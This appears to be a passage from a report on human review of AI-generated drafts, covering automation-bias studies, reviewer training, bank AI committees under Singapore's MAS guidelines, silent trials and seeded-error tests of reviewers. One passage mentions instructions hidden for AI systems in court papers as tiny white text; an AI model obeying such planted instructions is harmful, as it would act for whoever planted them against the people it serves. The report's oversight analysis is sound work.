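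Knowledge of AI may even make people overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, in which people used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test. They did better than a comparison population but overestimated their scores. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

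This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a course would make anyone overconfident. But it gives organizations a reason to measure reviewers' confidence as well as their catch rate. If a course raises average confidence from 60% to 80% but the catch rate only from 30% to 35%, reviewers may check less carefully at work than before.

### Meeting failures during training

Research on older kinds of automation supports letting trainees experience failures firsthand. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the software give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information they needed to verify its advice, though checking more does not guarantee catching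 every wrong diagnosis.

Teaching people explicitly about automation bias has also helped somewhat. In a simulated flying task, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that this training made people less likely to follow a wrong automated instruction, but did not make them less likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to flag. If the same is true of generated text, a warning about automation bias might help a doctor question a wrong dose but not notice that an allergy had been left out.

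The best evidence involving generative AI comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, in which participants resolved more silent defects after seeing their earlier results. But the experiment had no comparison group without this feedback.

A hospital that plans to train all its reviewers could run a better test at little extra cost. It could train a randomly chosen half first, give both halves the same letters with seeded errors, and train the rest afterward. Each group would need to make about 90 independent decisions on seeded errors for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 50%. With five errors per doctor, that means at least 18 doctors in each group. Some letters should contain no errors, so that the hospital can see whether trained doctors also raise more false alarms.

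The hospital should test the doctors again after a few months. Daily work contains far fewer errors than the practice letters, so doctors may gradually return to their old habits.

### Who carries the burden

Some critics think training asks too much of the people who receive it. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), based on workshops and observation in hospitals, argues that continuous "digital literacy" training adds to the strain on clinicians and gives a false sense of security. Clinicians are not software specialists, and some cannot refute an AI system's output however many courses they take. Making them the official overseers gives individuals responsibility for a difficult problem that belongs to the whole organization.

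Williams makes a similar criticism of the legal system. Training is cheap and easy to expand, and it lets an institution show that it is doing something. But teachers can't tell lawyers how often a tool fails at a given task if nobody has measured it. Some New York guidance directs legal aid organizations to establish error rates themselves.

This objection is stronger against courses that try to turn doctors or lawyers into AI experts than against lessons on checking a specific kind of output. A doctor doesn't need to understand a model to compare a dose with the chart, and Williams accepts that checking citations is a well-defined task with adequate software to support it. The organization can do the technical work itself by measuring how its system fails and giving reviewers a short, current list of what to check.

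The training time needed to prevent each error also depends on the length of the course. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 drafts a year, 5% are faulty, and training raises the doctor's catch rate from 30% to 50%. The doctor will catch ten more errors that year. A 20-hour course would therefore take two hours per additional error caught, while an hour of practice with feedback would take six minutes if it works as well.

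Even good training can't give reviewers access to the source or time to check the output. If doctors find most seeded errors when they have ten minutes per letter but few when they have two, the hospital should give them more time or fewer letters rather than another training course.

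## Committees that approve and oversee AI use

In some organizations, an AI committee decides how many drafts a reviewer checks in a day, which vendor's model writes them and which customers receive them. Reviewers usually can't make these decisions themselves. In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how selected banks managed AI. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) reports that a number of these banks had created committees with members from data and analytics, risk management, legal and compliance, technology, audit and the business units. These committees often set common rules for AI across the bank, assess uses that need advice from several departments, and update the rules as the bank's use of AI changes.

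### A reply-drafting tool goes before the committee

Suppose a bank's customer service department wants to use an AI tool to draft replies to customers' emails. A vendor would supply the language model, and an employee would check each draft before sending it. The committee's members would probably ask different questions.

| Member | Question about the tool |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Which customers would a wrong reply hurt most? |
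| Data and analytics | How often are the drafts wrong, and who judged them? |
| Technology | Where does the vendor store the emails, and will it announce changes to the model? |
| Legal and compliance | If a reply misstates a fee, does the bank have to honor it? |
| Risk management | What happens if the same error reaches hundreds of customers? |
| Audit | Could someone find out a year later who approved a given reply? |

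The auditor may prefer to advise without voting, since internal audit later has to examine the committee's decisions independently.

The bank then adds the tool to its inventory of AI uses. According to *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, the inventory also helps banks keep each use within its approved scope, such as a particular purpose, country and computer system. Here the department asks to use the tool for all emails from personal customers in Singapore. If the mortgage team later wants it to draft letters to borrowers, that new use needs its own approval. Some banks have built online portals for identifying and classifying AI, and the staff who oversee model risk may make the final decision on whether a product counts as AI.

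Next, the committee rates the tool's risk. The banks in the MAS review considered the AI's impact on the bank and other people, its complexity, and how heavily the bank relied on it. MAS later proposed guidelines with the same three factors, and Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains that reliance includes how closely people oversee the AI. A bank that assumes its reviewers catch most errors may give the tool a low risk rating and so test it less, even though testing is how it would find out if the assumption is wrong.

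### A trial run before approval

The committee needs to know how often the tool's drafts are wrong, so that its approval rests on more than assumptions. Duke University's health system, in North Carolina, has a useful way of finding this out, described in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022). The framework was designed for models that predict, for example, whether a patient will get worse, not for models that generate text. The health system was overseeing 52 models this way at the time.

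After development, a model at Duke goes through a "silent evaluation", in which it runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. This lets the hospital discover errors before they can affect anyone's care. Duke then tests the model's effectiveness in use before general deployment, with a review between stages.

The bank could do the same by having the tool draft replies to real emails for a month while employees answer them as usual, without seeing the drafts. Experienced staff would then check a sample of the drafts against the customers' accounts and the bank's rules. This takes more judgment than checking a prediction, because most emails have more than one acceptable reply.

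Say the committee decides that no more than 1.5% of replies may contain an error after review. If a share p of drafts is faulty, reviewers have to catch at least

1 − 1.5%/p

of the faulty ones. The next table applies this to made-up results from a silent trial and compares it with reviewers who catch 30% of errors.

| Emails about | Drafts per day | Faulty before review | Faulty after review | Catch rate needed |
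|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and fees | 700 | 2% | 1.4% | 25% |
| Disputed payments | 200 | 6% | 4.2% | 75% |
| Financial hardship | 100 | 20% | 14% | 92.5% |

Only the emails about accounts and fees meet the limit. The committee could therefore approve the tool with conditions:

- Employees use it only for emails about accounts and fees.
- No reviewer checks more than 100 drafts a day.
- The vendor gives notice before it changes the model, and the bank then repeats the trial.
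- The software sends only the version that the reviewer approved.
- The approval expires after six months unless the committee renews it.

### Monitoring the tool and stopping it

Once the tool is in use, the committee can see patterns that individual reviewers can't. Suppose one draft in 200 gives the wrong deadline for claiming back a fee. If seven reviewers each check 100 drafts a day, each receives an average of 2.5 drafts with this error in a five-day week. A reviewer who catches 30% of them notices fewer than one a week on average and could easily take it for a one-off. If all seven log their corrections, the committee will see about five reports of the error each week. It can then warn every reviewer and have the prompt changed.

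The committee can also protect reviewers' time. At 3 minutes per draft, seven people need five hours each a day to check 700 drafts. If the department moved three of them to other work, the remaining four, working the same hours, would have about 1.7 minutes per draft. Under Lijo's model of checking time, this would lower a 30% catch rate to about 18%, and about 1.6% of replies would go out with an error. Because of the limit of 100 drafts per person, the department can't make this change without going back to the committee.

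Corrections reveal only the errors that reviewers notice, so the committee also needs someone to check replies that have already been sent. One possible rule is to check 200 sent replies thoroughly each week and pause the tool if eight or more contain an error. If the true error rate is at the 1.5% limit, this rule would pause the tool in only about 1% of weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of a pause in any given week is 79%. If it doubles to 3%, the chance is 25% in any given week and about 69% over four weeks. At ten minutes per reply, this checking would take more than 33 hours a week.

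A committee that meets once a month can't apply such a rule itself, because almost 15,000 replies would go out between meetings. It has to authorize someone to pause the tool immediately, preferably someone outside the department that benefits from it.

Pausing also requires enough people to do the work without AI. If each reply takes 8 minutes to write, writing 700 a day takes about 93 hours of work, compared with 35 hours to check drafts. A bank that has kept only the seven reviewers can't answer everyone on the day the tool stops. The committee may then hesitate to stop it, even if it has the formal power to, unless it made a plan for the extra work a condition of approval.

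### What Singapore will expect from 2027

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on October 7, 2026. According to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026), they apply in two stages to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 7, 2027. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists October 7, 2028 as the start date for the expectations on staff capability and on controls over an AI system's life cycle.

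Under Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions, boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks effectively, with clear accountability, and set out how much AI risk the institution is willing to take. Institutions should also manage AI risks throughout the life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions remain accountable for AI that others develop or operate for them. The bank with the reply-drafting tool would therefore be accountable for a wrong reply, even though a vendor supplied the tool.

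The November 2025 draft was more specific about committees and reviewers. According to *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the compliance consultancy Waystone, MAS expected institutions with material exposure to AI risk to have a cross-functional committee. Institutions that used little AI still needed basic controls, such as rules on which uses to allow.

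Under the draft, the people who monitor AI should have the ability and authority to do so, and institutions should design their systems to make oversight easier. Hogan Lovells adds that institutions should regularly review their controls on human oversight. A bank could do this by confirming that it has assigned a qualified reviewer to every tool, but it would learn far more by measuring how many errors the reviewers catch.

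The two stages could leave a year in which human review lowers a tool's risk rating before the bank has shown that the review works. The draft guidelines treated risk ratings as part of risk management systems and human oversight as a life cycle control. If the final guidelines do the same, a bank will have to rate the risk of its tools a year before it has to meet the expectations for reviewers.

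In March 2026, MAS published a handbook it developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. It contains 17 recommendations, each with suggested practices, and case studies from the participating firms. Its first part covers how to set up AI oversight and clarify who is responsible for it, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. The Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on generative AI that month, based on more than 30 uses of the technology by its members. One of its two case studies covers extracting and summarizing documents, and the other covers generating code.

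Summarizing is the closer of the two cases to the reply-drafting tool, since a reviewer can compare a summary with its source. But a reply also makes promises on the bank's behalf, so the committee would need further safeguards, such as checking each promise against current fees and deadlines. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether additional guidance on AI agents is needed, which will matter to this bank if it ever wants the tool to refund fees as well as draft replies.

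### Approval of a secure tool

The technology division of the New York courts controls which AI tools judges and staff may use. Its approval certifies that a product is technologically safe, but not that it suits a given task. A judge could easily assume that someone has also tested an approved tool on the kind of work judges do.

Williams reports that the courts' policy treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may invent citations and analysis. This includes tools that run on a private model, which may be more secure but can still invent a case. The policy treats translation and transcription tools as less sensitive, but it doesn't provide error rates that would help a judge decide how closely to check a translation.

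The committee that wrote the policy was not set up to produce such figures. Its members are judges, court administrators, lawyers and academics who serve when their other duties allow. Williams considers this structure suited to issuing guidance rather than producing evidence. At least one judge has improvised reliability tests of an AI tool while deciding a dispute.

A bank's committee could make the same mistake with the reply-drafting tool. The technology department might confirm that the vendor encrypts customers' emails, stores them in Singapore and doesn't train its models on them. These checks are useful, but a tool that passes them could still be wrong about financial hardship in 20% of drafts. The committee can reduce the risk of confusion by recording which tasks each tool is approved for. The entry for this tool would show that it has passed a security check for all customer emails,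 but an accuracy test only for those about accounts and fees.

Adding experts to a committee doesn't help it judge how well reviewers catch AI errors if nobody has tested this. Even experienced members who have all read the same vendor's brochure still have only the vendor's claims as evidence.

### Whether more people catch more errors

Around 2000, aviation researchers tested a version of the intuitive idea that a group will catch errors one person would miss. The automation in their tests gave instructions and warnings instead of writing text.

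In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flying task. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong automated instruction, but crews were as likely as individuals to follow one, and as likely to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged.

The participants were students, but professional pilots also showed automation bias. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) tested airline-style crews in a simulator and found that neither training nor on-screen reminders to verify the automation's information had an effect on the bias. The flights included a false warning of an engine fire, and some pilots later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

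One possible explanation is that each person relies on the other to check. If a reviewer who catches 30% of errors alone catches only 16% when a colleague will read the same draft, the two together catch

1 − 0.84² ≈ 29%,

so the second reviewer adds nothing. The pilots also sat side by side and saw the same instruments at the same time. Two bank employees who read a draft separately, and record their findings before they talk, would be more independent of each other than a crew, so the aviation results may be too pessimistic for them.

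More recent work gives another reason to keep reviewers apart at first. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had groups and individuals predict whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a classification model rather than a generative one. Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overturned wrong advice, they were more confident in their decision than individuals were. In a 2024 follow-up, the researchers had a language model play devil's advocate in group discussions. Having it argue against the AI's recommendation showed some promise for helping groups rely on the AI more appropriately. A committee could give one of its members this role whenever a department presents a tool.

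Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. In a later experiment, students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This is a reason for the bank to judge reviewers on the accuracy of the replies they send, not only on how many they handle.

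None of these experiments tested a committee that oversees many reviewers, sets their workload and can withdraw a tool. MAS carried out its 2024 review to gather good practices, so the review is evidence of how banks organize committees, but not of whether committees reduce escaped errors. A bank with several service centers could measure the effect on escaped errors by introducing the committee's conditions at half of them first. The bank would have to check about 900 sent replies from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in escaped errors from 5% to 2.5% of replies.

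### Testing reviewers before counting on them

The example depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 30% of errors. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, Hopkins argues that organizations should not accept such assumptions. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and operational risk, would reject any risk assessment that lists "human review" as a safeguard without explaining what the reviewer can see, check and stop. He wants evidence that reviewers can catch realistic errors under their actual working conditions.

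Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that organizations insert known errors into the work, measure how many their reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the AI must defer. Neely bases the argument on Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, which is only indirect evidence about people who check text, but the proposed test would measure their performance directly.

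The bank should look for the seeded errors in the final version of each reply, just before the software would send it, because that version may not include the reviewer's corrections. In *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft was filed. A test that checked only the lawyer's corrections would have counted this as a success.

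Reviewers also need access to the right material. Hopkins describes AI-generated court transcripts that carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. At the bank, a reviewer who can't open the customer's account has no similar way to check a balance in a draft, so a low catch rate would be a reason to change the software rather than the reviewer. In another case, someone hid instructions for AI systems in court papers, using tiny white text on a white background. A customer could do the same in an email, so the reviewer should see the text that the model received.

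The main practical objection is the size of the test. With 80 seeded errors, a measured catch rate of 30% could reflect a true rate of 20%, in which case 1.6% of the replies about accounts and fees would go out with an error, which is over the committee's limit. Using 320 seeded errors would halve the margin of error, but at one seeded error in every 50 drafts, the test would need 16,000 drafts, or about 23 working days. That is feasible for a tool this busy but not for one that drafts ten letters a week. Seeding at that rate would also double the share of faulty drafts from 2% to 4%, which might make reviewers more alert.

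Employees may reasonably object if managers use the results to rank them. With 320 errors spread over seven reviewers, each would face about 46, and the margin of error for one person's score would be around 13 percentage points. The test can measure how well the group does, but a reviewer who scores 25% may be no worse than one who scores 40%. People who fear for their jobs might also flag almost everything, so the committee should count false alarms as well. It could also promise to use the results only for decisions about the tool and the workload.

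A pass mark could be hard to set. Many groups of reviewers in published experiments would fail a requirement to catch 75% of errors, the rate needed for emails about disputed payments. That would be a good reason not to let the tool draft those replies if employees make fewer errors without it. But if 8% of the replies they write themselves contain errors, refusing a tool that leaves errors in 4.2% would make customers worse off. The committee therefore needs to test a sample of replies that employees wrote themselves, and may find that its limit was unrealistic.

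Test results also go out of date. Hopkins points out that a safeguard changes when the volume of work grows or experienced staff leave, even if its description in the risk register stays the same. The committee could require a new test after any large change in the model, the workload or the team. Hopkins also wants organizations to record how much work checking creates. If a tool saves ten minutes of drafting but an experienced employee spends fifteen minutes checking the result, the bank loses five minutes and the work moves to someone whose time is probably more expensive.

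For minor uses, such as drafts of internal meeting notes, a full test may cost more than the errors would. The committee can still allow these uses with an untested reviewer, as long as the error rate would be acceptable even if the reviewer caught nothing. The reply-drafting tool would not meet this condition even for emails about accounts and fees, because 2% of its drafts are faulty and the limit is 1.5%. The bank would have to test its reviewers or improve the drafts before using the tool.
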